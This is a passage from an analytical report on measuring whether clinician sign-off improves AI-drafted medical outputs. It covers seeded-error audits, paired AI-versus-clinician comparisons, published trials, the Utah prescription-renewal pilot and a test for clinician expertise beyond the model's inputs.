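After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use, even though the group had let about two thirds of the errors through. These answers don't measure how well the physicians thought they had reviewed the drafts.

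The other 14 drafts could have provided a false-correction rate, but neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project reports one. A hospital therefore can't tell from the published catch rate of about a third alone whether these physicians' reviews improved the replies overall.

### Catch rates in other studies

Clinicians have done better elsewhere, mostly on tasks that resemble sign-off less. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists in China 100 reports, half of them correct and half containing a total of 64 planted errors. The errors included a missing "no" before "fracture", left for right, and millimetres for centimetres. On average, the radiologists found about 65% of all the errors and about 62% of the omissions. The best reader, a senior radiologist, found 60 of the 64 errors, and the worst,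 a resident, found 23. Each reader also raised false alarms on 2% to 8% of reports.

Detection rates were higher in an earlier test with similar errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that when Gertz and colleagues seeded errors in a set of 200 radiology reports, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

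The two doctors who tested *MEDEC* read 569 texts between them. Across the five error types, one doctor flagged between 72% and 83% of the erroneous texts, and the other between 43% and 82%. The 43% is for wrong causal organisms, and the whole test set had only 18 of those errors. Fox and colleagues cite the doctors' accuracy on the exam-based texts, 0.81 and 0.69, and rightly warn that it is not a catch rate. Accuracy also counts correct texts left unflagged, and about half the texts were correct, so a doctor who flagged nothing would have scored close to 0.5.

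Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used real omissions instead of planted ones. Three clinicians, all co-authors, compared AI-written summaries with their sources and highlighted important facts that were missing. Without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions that an AI model had labelled beforehand. They reached that figure by highlighting about 33 sentences per document, and only 15% of their highlights matched a labelled omission. When they edited the summaries, they did not always add the missing facts they had found, and the omission rate fell by only about 12 percentage points.

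| | Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | errors in drafted replies, 4 of 18 drafts | 25–35% for each error |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | missing facts, with the source to hand | 50% (20–70% by clinician) |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | slips in reports, half of them erroneous | 65% (36–94% by reader) |
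| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors | one wrong fact, in about half of the texts | 43–83% by doctor and error type |

The higher figures come from people who were asked to hunt for errors in material where about half the documents had one, and many of those errors were visible on the page. In *MEDEC*, each error planted in a hospital note had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, whereas an invented aspirin allergy may contradict nothing in it. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to get replies ready to send, which is much closer to sign-off, so a third is probably the better starting guess for the share of errors caught in a busy inbox. That guess comes from one group of 20 people, and a hospital should replace it with results from its own audit.

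### How precise is the result?

Suppose six clinicians each review 50 drafts, ten with one planted error each and 40 correct. At the 4.5 minutes per note mentioned earlier, the reviews take 22.5 hours in total. The clinicians catch 21 of the 60 planted errors, so the estimated catch rate is 35%.

Another 60 errors would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way of showing how different. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

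[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a reviewer catches 21 of 60 seeded errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is about 24% to 48%. This rules out a reviewer who catches most errors, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer catches a quarter of them or nearly half. The Wilson interval is better here than the simpler "plus or minus" formula because it still works for rates close to zero, as false-correction rates usually are.

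Suppose the clinicians also introduce errors into six of the 240 correct drafts, a false-correction rate of 2.5%, with an interval of about 1.2% to 5.3%. A second group of clinicians might catch the same 21 errors but introduce errors into 24 correct drafts, a rate of 10%. If the system normally gets 20% of drafts wrong, the first group removes a net five errors per hundred drafts, while the second adds a net one. An audit that used only seeded drafts would show identical results for the two groups because it would not measure false corrections.

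The audit needs many correct drafts because false corrections are rare. If a clinician reviews 14 correct drafts and makes no false corrections, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

These intervals treat every review as independent, which is too optimistic. Some clinicians are simply better at this than others. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the three clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions without help, so the 50.4% average depends heavily on who took part. The usual correction divides the number of reviews by the design effect:

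design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of seeded drafts per clinician, and *ρ* measures how much more alike two reviews by the same clinician are than two reviews by different ones. The spread among the 12 radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues gives a *ρ* of about 0.11. With ten seeded drafts per clinician, the design effect is about 2, so the 60 reviews carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The table shows the result for different numbers of clinicians, with 21 of 60 errors caught in each case.

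| Clinicians | Seeded drafts each | Effective number of reviews | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 24–48% |
| 30 | 2 | 54 | 24–48% |
| 6 | 10 | 30 | 21–53% |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 18–57% |

The radiologists ranged from residents to seniors, so *ρ* may be lower among clinicians with similar experience. With only three clinicians, even the last interval is too narrow, because three people are too few to estimate *ρ* well. Either way, testing many clinicians briefly is better than testing a few at length.

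Reviews also cluster by error. Biro and colleagues collected 80 reviews of erroneous drafts, but those drafts contained only four different errors. Adding physicians would have made the estimated catch rate for those four more precise, but would have revealed little about other errors. A hospital with 60 seeded drafts should plant 60 different errors, or close to it.

These results don't support judging individual clinicians, because one who catches three of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

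### When the planted errors are unlike the real ones

Airports have used planted errors routinely for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe systems that project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Many countries require this, partly to keep screeners alert to threats they almost never see and partly to identify those who detect too few. But the projected images sometimes have visual flaws or show unlikely scenarios. If screeners learn to recognise these flaws, they may get good at detecting projected images rather than real threats.

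Planted text can have the same problem. Fox and colleagues measured how often an AI judge scored a flawed note below its correct version. The rate was 0.94 for errors of added or altered content that the researchers had constructed, but 0.83 for errors that people with medical training had written for *MEDEC*. The drop could be larger or smaller for clinicians facing real errors, because the study used an AI judge and both sets of errors were artificial. The simplest remedy is to use real errors as seeds. When the hospital corrects its sample of drafts, it can leave in some of the errors it finds, since it already knows where they are. It can also show colleagues a mixture of real and planted errors, and revise the planted ones if colleagues can pick them out.

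An audit can also use realistic errors in the wrong proportions. Say reviewers catch 60% of errors of commission and 20% of omissions. If half the planted errors are of each kind, the audit gives a catch rate of 40%. But if 80% of the system's real errors are omissions, reviewers will catch only 28% of its real errors. The hospital should therefore weight the catch rate for each type by how often the system makes that type of error. Serious but very rare errors may never turn up in a sample of real drafts, so the hospital should plant a few anyway, perhaps taken from incident reports, and report the results for those separately.

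### When reviewers know about the test, or errors are rare

Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, though they may take less care because no patient depends on the result. Auditors can check for either change by comparing review times in the logs. If clinicians normally spend two minutes on a draft but spend four during the audit, the catch rate from the audit is probably not their normal one. Live seeding reduces the problem, especially if months pass between the announcement and most of the planted errors.

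The rarity of targets may matter even more, because people may search differently when they rarely find one. Breast screening is the classic example, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a typical laboratory search task, the target is present half the time.

After their nine months of live seeding, Evans and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary practice than in the session. The cancers were the same, so the difference can't be due to some being harder to see. The likely explanation is that cancer is rare in ordinary practice, but the radiologists presumably also knew that the session was a test, and the comparison doesn't fully separate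 the two effects.

Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than one in five contained an error. If errors are rarer than that in a real inbox, physicians may catch fewer than a third of them. The same caution applies to the radiology tests. Shen and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test and say that its detection rates don't predict routine performance. Half the reports in their test contained an error, whereas in their sample of 800 real reports, 14.6% had an error that their AI model found and radiologists confirmed.

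A clinician using the scribes from the three-scribe audit would see mistakes often, but critical errors, such as a missing allergy, would be much less common. A clinician who is used to fixing small mistakes may stay alert in general and still not expect a critical one.

The remedy is to plant errors about as rarely as real errors occur. If the hospital seeds one draft in 50, it needs 3,000 drafts to get 60 planted errors. Reviewing them in simulation at 4.5 minutes each would take 225 hours, which is hardly practical. In live work, 20 clinicians who each sign 15 drafts a day would review them in ten working days. A hospital that can only run simulations could plant errors in one draft in five for one group of clinicians and one in 20 for another. If the second group catches a smaller share, the hospital has a rough idea of how far its main result overstates the catch rate.

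A hospital could keep planting errors permanently, so that clinicians see enough of them to stay alert. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this idea in two laboratory experiments, comparing a protocol that added extra test cases with Australia's system of having two people read each mammogram. In the first experiment, the extra cases shifted the readers' threshold for reporting a tumour, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that readers became better at telling tumours from normal tissue. If permanent seeding makes clinicians readier to change drafts, their catch rate and false-correction rate will both rise. A hospital that tries it should therefore keep including correct drafts and track both rates.

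## Comparing AI alone with AI plus clinician

A seeded-error audit measures how clinicians handle planted errors. A hospital can measure how review changes its real outputs by scoring each draft and its final version against the same reference standard, then counting how often review corrected a wrong output and how often it made a correct one wrong. The draft represents AI alone, so each output serves as its own control.

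### The paired design

Suppose a hospital scores 400 outputs in this way.

| | Final version correct | Final version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft wrong** | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| **Draft correct** | 311 | 9 | 320 |
| **Total** | 333 | 67 | 400 |

Clinicians fix 22 wrong outputs and make nine correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong outputs falls from 80 to 67. The net gain is 13 correct outputs, or 3.25 percentage points in accuracy.

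McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, shows how easily chance could produce such a gain. It uses only the 31 outputs that changed between right and wrong. If the review did as much harm as good, each of the 31 would be as likely to be a fix as a spoiled output, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to nine, in either direction, is:

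*p* = 2 · [C(31,0) + C(31,1) + … + C(31,9)] / 2³¹ ≈ 0.03

Here C(31,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from 31. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 6 percentage points. The hospital can be fairly confident that review helps, but it knows very little about how much it helps.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. If the hospital had instead released 400 drafts without review and reviewed a different 400, the same two error rates would give a *p* of about 0.24, because one group might have had harder cases. The hospital would need nearly four times as many outputs in each group to match the precision of the paired design.

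The strength of the evidence depends on the number of changes as well as the net gain. A review that corrected 60 outputs and made 47 correct ones wrong would also have a net gain of 13, but with a *p* of about 0.25. A hospital that expects rates like those in the table should plan for roughly 600 outputs, since a test on 400 would often miss a real effect of this size.

When the clinician signs a draft unchanged, the draft and the final version are identical, so they don't affect the net gain. A hospital that wants only the net gain can therefore score just the outputs that clinicians edited. It also needs to score the unedited ones if it wants the catch rate and the false-correction rate.

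As in a seeded audit, changes by the same clinician are not fully independent, so the hospital should calculate the interval by resampling clinicians, each with all their outputs, instead of single outputs. At 4.5 minutes per output, clinicians spend about two hours and 20 minutes on review for each net error removed.

The draft is also an imperfect stand-in for AI alone. A clinician who expects to edit the note may leave an examination finding unsaid and type it in later, but might say it aloud if nobody were going to edit the note. The draft would then be worse than the notes the hospital would get without review.

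Raters can score each output both before and after clinician review, so a paired comparison works for output quality. To compare patient outcomes, a hospital has to randomise, because each patient receives only one version.

### Trials on written cases

Most published evidence comes from a different design, in which researchers give clinicians written cases, randomise whether they may use AI, and have the AI answer the same cases alone. The randomised comparison measures how access to AI affects clinicians' answers. The AI-alone comparison is usually an addition based on few AI answers.

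*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started much of the later debate. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources only. Blinded physicians scored the answers on a rubric that gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

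GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI. The difference between 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it needs careful interpretation, though people still quote it as if the trial had shown that physicians make AI perform worse. The 92% comes from 18 answers, three for each case. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone against the physicians without AI (GPT-4 scored 16 points higher, with an interval from 2 to 30), but they report no such test against the physicians who had GPT-4. The scores are marks for reasoning, so 92% doesn't mean that GPT-4 got 92% of the diagnoses right.

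Nobody knows why the physicians benefited so little from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six cases with a GPT-4 system they had set up for collaboration. The AI and the clinician each analysed the case, and the system then laid out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Neither AI-assisted score differed significantly from the score of the AI alone, reported as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results (apparently a median and a mean).

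The trial is weak evidence that clinicians and AI together are as good as AI alone. The AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers, and the trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference between the two workflows. It could easily have missed a three-point gain or loss from clinician review.

Everett and colleagues could have run the paired comparison above, which would have been a better test. In their AI-first arm, the AI answered before the clinician did, so all 108 cases had a draft and a final answer. They scored only a sample of the AI's answers to get the AI-alone figure, and the paired comparison would have required scoring the other 78. They did compare pairs in the other arm, where scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after clinicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. But those pairs compare a clinician's answers before and after seeing the AI's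 analysis, so they measure what the AI adds to the clinician's work.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark, includes in its current version a larger trial with a newer model. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice at Stanford. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had judged which actions were appropriate in each of the 100 cases and how harmful it would be to get them wrong. Physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone.

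The chat transcripts suggest that the difference arose because physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's answers in the chats. So the physicians contributed good ideas that the AI's answers lacked, but they lost more by leaving out the AI's good ideas.

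A recommendation made in a chat reaches the plan only if the physician copies it there, whereas one in a draft awaiting signature stays unless the physician deletes it. Clinicians who sign drafts may therefore lose fewer good recommendations than the physicians in this trial did, but they would also let more bad ones through.

Wu and colleagues also had a second AI model revise the first model's plan. This helped only some of the time, depending mainly on whether the final reviewer was a strong model. Models from different companies did better together than a model checking its own work. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first model's drafts should therefore probably choose a strong one from a different company.

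Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested whether AI helps physicians diagnose and whether physicians help AI, using 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians made more accurate diagnoses after seeing a ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models. When the models were given physicians' lists, pooled lists from several physicians made them more accurate, but a single physician's list sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. This second test measures what clinicians add to AI, as a study of review should, but the model still produces the final diagnosis. The single-physician result is more relevant to review because one clinician normally signs each output.

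### When does adding a person help?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

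The average hides a split. Where AI was better than people, the combination did worse than AI alone, by 0.54. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, and so presumably beat the AI by more. One set of experiments within the review used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
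| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a hospital should suspect that clinician review will not help on tasks where its clinicians, working unaided, do clearly worse than the AI, and it should measure the effect of review on those tasks first.

The 2026 update on generative AI, described earlier, found an effect in the same direction (*g* = −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain this.

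Neither number is a forecast for clinical notes. Results varied widely between experiments, and in the 2024 analysis about 85% of them came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people produced open-ended content, which is closer to editing a note or reply, the combination did slightly better (0.19), but the difference could have been chance. Using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline also makes the combination look a little worse than it is, because the better score is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

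### What a written case leaves out

In a written case, a clinician has already taken the history, examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down in order. Goh and colleagues also replaced some medical terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash", so that the wording did not give the answer away. The physicians in the trial could not look at the rash, ask another question or notice that the patient seemed frightened. The catch rate should include errors that a clinician would catch by doing these things, but these trials count none of them.

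The prompt also favours AI alone. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several attempts before testing GPT-4 with it, while the physicians had to write their own. When Everett and colleagues supplied the AI's instructions, physicians with AI came much closer to the AI's own score. That fits the idea that prompting caused much of the gap in the Goh trial, but the two trials also differed in graders, physicians and workflow. In most sign-off systems the supplier writes the prompt, so clinicians largely avoid this disadvantage.

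Scoring can favour AI too. Wu and colleagues built their list of possible actions from the suggestions of eight language models, so a physician would get no credit for a good idea that none of the models had suggested. Their automatic grader also tended to count an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and physicians leave a lot implied because they are used to writing for colleagues. The instructions did ask physicians to be complete, and specialists rated every action, so the scoring may explain only part of the gap.

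Goh et al. and Everett et al. used the same six cases, so their results may not hold for other patients.

Another problem is that clinicians can change what the AI produces. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model answered alone, then again after seeing a simulated clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis.

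Seeing an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis made the models include it 20.4 percentage points more often, although some of that gain was copying. Input that left out the correct diagnosis made them include it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while that of Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that raters judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

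Everett and colleagues saw the same thing with real physicians. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% of cases where the AI went first.

"AI alone" can mean AI output without a clinician's sign-off, or output produced without any clinician input. For example, if a clinician types "probably migraine" into the chart and the AI drafts a plan that treats migraine, the draft already contains the clinician's judgement, right or wrong. Dropping the sign-off would not remove that judgement, but taking the clinician out of the process would. A hospital should log what the clinician entered before the AI produced the draft. If it is considering removing the clinician altogether, it should also generate a second draft without that input and score both.

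### A comparison on real visits

At Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care clinic, patients answer about 25 questions in a chat before a physician sees them by video. An AI system from the company K Health uses the answers and the patient's record to suggest a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared these suggestions with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits from the summer of 2024. Experienced physicians graded both on a four-point scale from optimal to potentially harmful. The AI got the better grade in 20.8% of visits, the physician got the better grade in 11.3%, and the grades were equal in the rest.

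These grades fit the four-way table if the top two count as right and the bottom two as wrong. The AI was then wrong in about 14% of visits, and the physician was right in 60% of those. But the physician was wrong in about 18% of the visits where the AI was right. Out of every 100 visits, the physician was right and the AI wrong in about eight, and the reverse was true in about 15.

Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and Zeltzer and colleagues don't know how many did. The comparison may largely be between AI alone and physicians alone, so it does not establish that review had a catch rate of 60% and a false-correction rate of 18%, or that it made care worse.

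The graders also knew which decisions were the AI's, and employees of K Health, which paid for the study, took part in the grading. The visits covered only types of complaint on which the AI had already done well in testing. The researchers left out another 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because the AI had given no advice when its confidence was too low. AI alone would not have given those patients a full plan.

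Even so, physicians in the study did better than the AI when they had information that written cases miss, such as a change in the patient's story between the chat and the video call, or visible signs such as bleeding on the surface of an eye or thrush in the mouth. They also sent fewer people to the emergency department unnecessarily. The AI did better at ordering the right tests, following guidelines and noticing warning signs such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer. The graders had transcripts but no video, so they may have undervalued what the physicians saw.

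### The JAMA dispute

In a JAMA essay published on 17 August 2026, Emanuel and his co-authors used these comparisons to argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than either physicians alone or physicians who supervise AI. They make this prediction for taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

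epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. On a set of 377 complex cases, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis at the top of its list 60% of the time. Internists who worked through some of those cases managed 15.9%. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 37%. These are large differences, but neither comparison includes physicians who had the AI's output. They support the claim that AI beats unaided physicians. For the claim that supervision lowers accuracy, Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues and the meta-analysis of 106 experiments.

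They also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. This is apparently *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which found generative AI about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Old studies probably understate what AI can do now, but the trial of GPT-4 is old too. A better model raises the score of AI alone and also gives the supervising physician better output to work with, so the gap between AI alone and AI plus physician could widen or narrow. The trial with GPT-5.4 is better evidence for Emanuel's side because the gap persisted in 2026.

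The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the conclusion. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte said that physicians have to be in the loop, and questioned whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practising medicine. The AMA's new framework lists human connection and clinical judgement among the physician's lasting responsibilities. Part of this is a view about what care ought to include, which evidence about error rates could not refute. A patient might reasonably want a doctor even if the doctor adds nothing to accuracy. But if the AMA also means that review makes the AI's decisions safer, researchers can measure whether it does.

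Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, objects to judging AI by measurable steps, such as choosing the right test. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), he argues that doing better on such steps has often failed to make patients better. His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure. Ranji also co-authored *First, do NOHARM*, so he isn't objecting because he thinks the AI scores badly. The Kenyan trial supports his warning about these measures, but it tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't show whether supervision helps.

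A randomized trial in real patients would settle most of the factual dispute, but none of the trials above used the design it needs. Researchers would randomly assign each AI output either to take effect at once or to go to a clinician first, then compare treatment failures, serious harm and patients' experience between the two groups. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, the group without review will do at least as well.

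Such a trial would have to be large. If serious harm happened to 1% of patients with review and 1.5% without it, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if clinicians reviewed every case and only the cases they wanted to change were randomised, since the other patients would receive the same output in both groups. But half of the randomised patients would then receive an output that a clinician had just called wrong. An ethics committee might accept that for the wording of a routine reply, but would be very unlikely to accept it for a dose.

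### Removing review in stages

A hospital can make the same comparison more cautiously by withdrawing review in stages. At first, a clinician approves every output before it takes effect. If that goes well, outputs take effect immediately and a clinician checks all of them afterwards, then later only a sample. At every stage, the hospital scores a random sample of outputs using the same standard. In the first stage, it also compares drafts with their final versions to predict how many more errors will reach patients once the review stops, and it tests that prediction in the next stage.

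Comparing outcomes before and after review is removed can mislead, because the model, the patients or the season may change at the same time. It is better to remove review from clinics or types of output in a random order, so that those with and without it can be compared over the same period. The hospital can also keep reviewing a random tenth of outputs after the change. Nobody can see how a given case would have turned out under the other arrangement, but randomising makes the two groups comparable.

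The first stage also needs to be long enough to show that serious errors are rare. If clinicians review 250 outputs and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. It takes about 3,800 outputs without a serious error to lower that limit to 0.1%. These figures also assume that reviewers would notice serious errors, which the seeded audits give good reason to doubt.

Utah is running the best-known experiment in letting AI act without a physician's approval. In January 2026, the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made the agreement under its power to temporarily relax rules for trials of new technology. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow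 AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. By October, Utah had four such pilots with different companies, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined.

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug, and the AI decides whether to continue it for 30, 60 or 90 days. An error can still be serious, for instance if the patient's kidney function has declined since the first prescription.

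Doctronic says that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported when the pilot began. If a physician would choose differently in only one case in 100, review can remove or add at most one error per 100 outputs. The 99% figure doesn't show who was right when the system and physician disagreed, or how serious the mistake was. It also applies to treatment plans, and agreement on renewals might be higher or lower.

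Agreement between the AI and a physician can also mislead when neither has the patient's full record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's usual in-person provider. Suppose another doctor has started the patient on a drug that interacts with the one up for renewal. If the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and a physician given the same information may both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

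In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter to the policy office about their concerns with the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce says that an agreement is not an endorsement of a company's technology and that the pilots are meant to produce data on AI's real-world effects. The most useful data for measuring what review adds would be the renewals that physicians changed during the period when they still checked them, with an independent judgement of whether the physician or the AI was right. Utah could then compare these with the errors found in a random sample of renewals that no physician had checked beforehand.

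## Testing whether clinicians know something the model does not

Clinicians may know something useful that the model does not, even when a study finds AI alone more accurate. A physician may notice that a patient looks grey and sweaty, which the model's data don't include, and still make worse decisions overall by handling everything else less well. A hospital that drops this physician's review loses information it might have found a way to use. Researchers can test for such knowledge separately from accuracy.

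The distinction matters because simple formulas have matched or beaten clinicians for decades. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) traces the finding to Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. Meehl later wrote that no other controversy in social science had produced such varied studies with such uniform results. People still make most high-stakes predictions, and one possible justification is that they have information the formulas lack.

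### Less accurate but better informed

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a made-up example in which the outcome *Y* depends on two things and some chance:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

Think of *Y* as how ill a patient becomes, *X* as the facts in the record, and *U* as what only the clinician can see at the bedside. The algorithm has *X* and uses it perfectly, so its forecast is simply *X*. The clinician has both but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative (+1 or −1), and is somewhat inconsistent:

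clinician's forecast = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise

Suppose *X* is uniformly distributed from −2 to 2, *U* is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, with 1 from chance and 0.33 from the missing *U*. The clinician's is 2.67: 1 from chance, 1 from the clinician's inconsistency, and 0.33 each from the crude treatment of *X* and *U*. Rescaling the clinician's forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible reduces the error only to 1.92.

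Unlike the algorithm's forecast, the clinician's contains information about *U*. An algorithm that also received the clinician's forecast could subtract the part that comes from *X* and use the rest to reduce its error to about 1.2. A hospital that compared the two forecasts only on accuracy would drop the clinician and lose this information.

A second clinician ignores *U* and forecasts sign(*X*) + noise. This clinician adds nothing to the algorithm but also has an error of 2.67, so comparing accuracy cannot distinguish the two clinicians.

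### The null hypothesis

The test starts by assuming that the clinician knows nothing extra. Given the model's inputs, the clinician's judgement is then independent of the outcome. With *Ŷ* for the judgement, this is:

*H*₀: *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

In other words, among patients who are identical in the model's data, those the clinician worried about do no worse than the rest. If they do worse, the clinician has useful information that no algorithm could extract from *X*.

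Even if the test finds no evidence that clinicians know something the model does not, review may still be worthwhile, because a clinician can also catch errors by using the same information better. For example, if an AI scribe leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned, a clinician could catch the omission using only the recording. To include such contributions, the hospital can let *X* be the model's output instead of its inputs. The test then shows whether the clinician adds anything to this particular model, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know about sign-off.

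### How ExpertTest works

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. It has seven steps:

1. For each patient, collect the model's inputs, the clinician's judgement and the outcome.
2. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each patient only once.
3. Count the errors in the clinicians' judgements, or calculate some other measure of loss.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other.
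5. Count the errors again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, say 1,000.
7. Work out how often the shuffled judgements did better than the real ones, deciding each tie at random.

If clinicians know nothing beyond the model's inputs, chance determines which of two patients with identical inputs got which judgement, so swapping the judgements should help as often as it hurts. If the real judgements beat nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. The share from step 7 is the *p*-value. The test doesn't require a theory of how clinicians think or a rival algorithm.

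In simulations of the made-up example, with 1,000 patients and 100 pairs, the test detected the clinician's use of *U* 94% of the time. When the researchers also matched the pairs on *U*, so that the clinician knew nothing extra, the test gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

### Emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The physicians had to decide whether to hospitalise each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine items such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

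The researchers treated hospitalisation as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

| Who goes into hospital | Share hospitalised | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes hospitalised | Other patients sent home |
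|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physician chose | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

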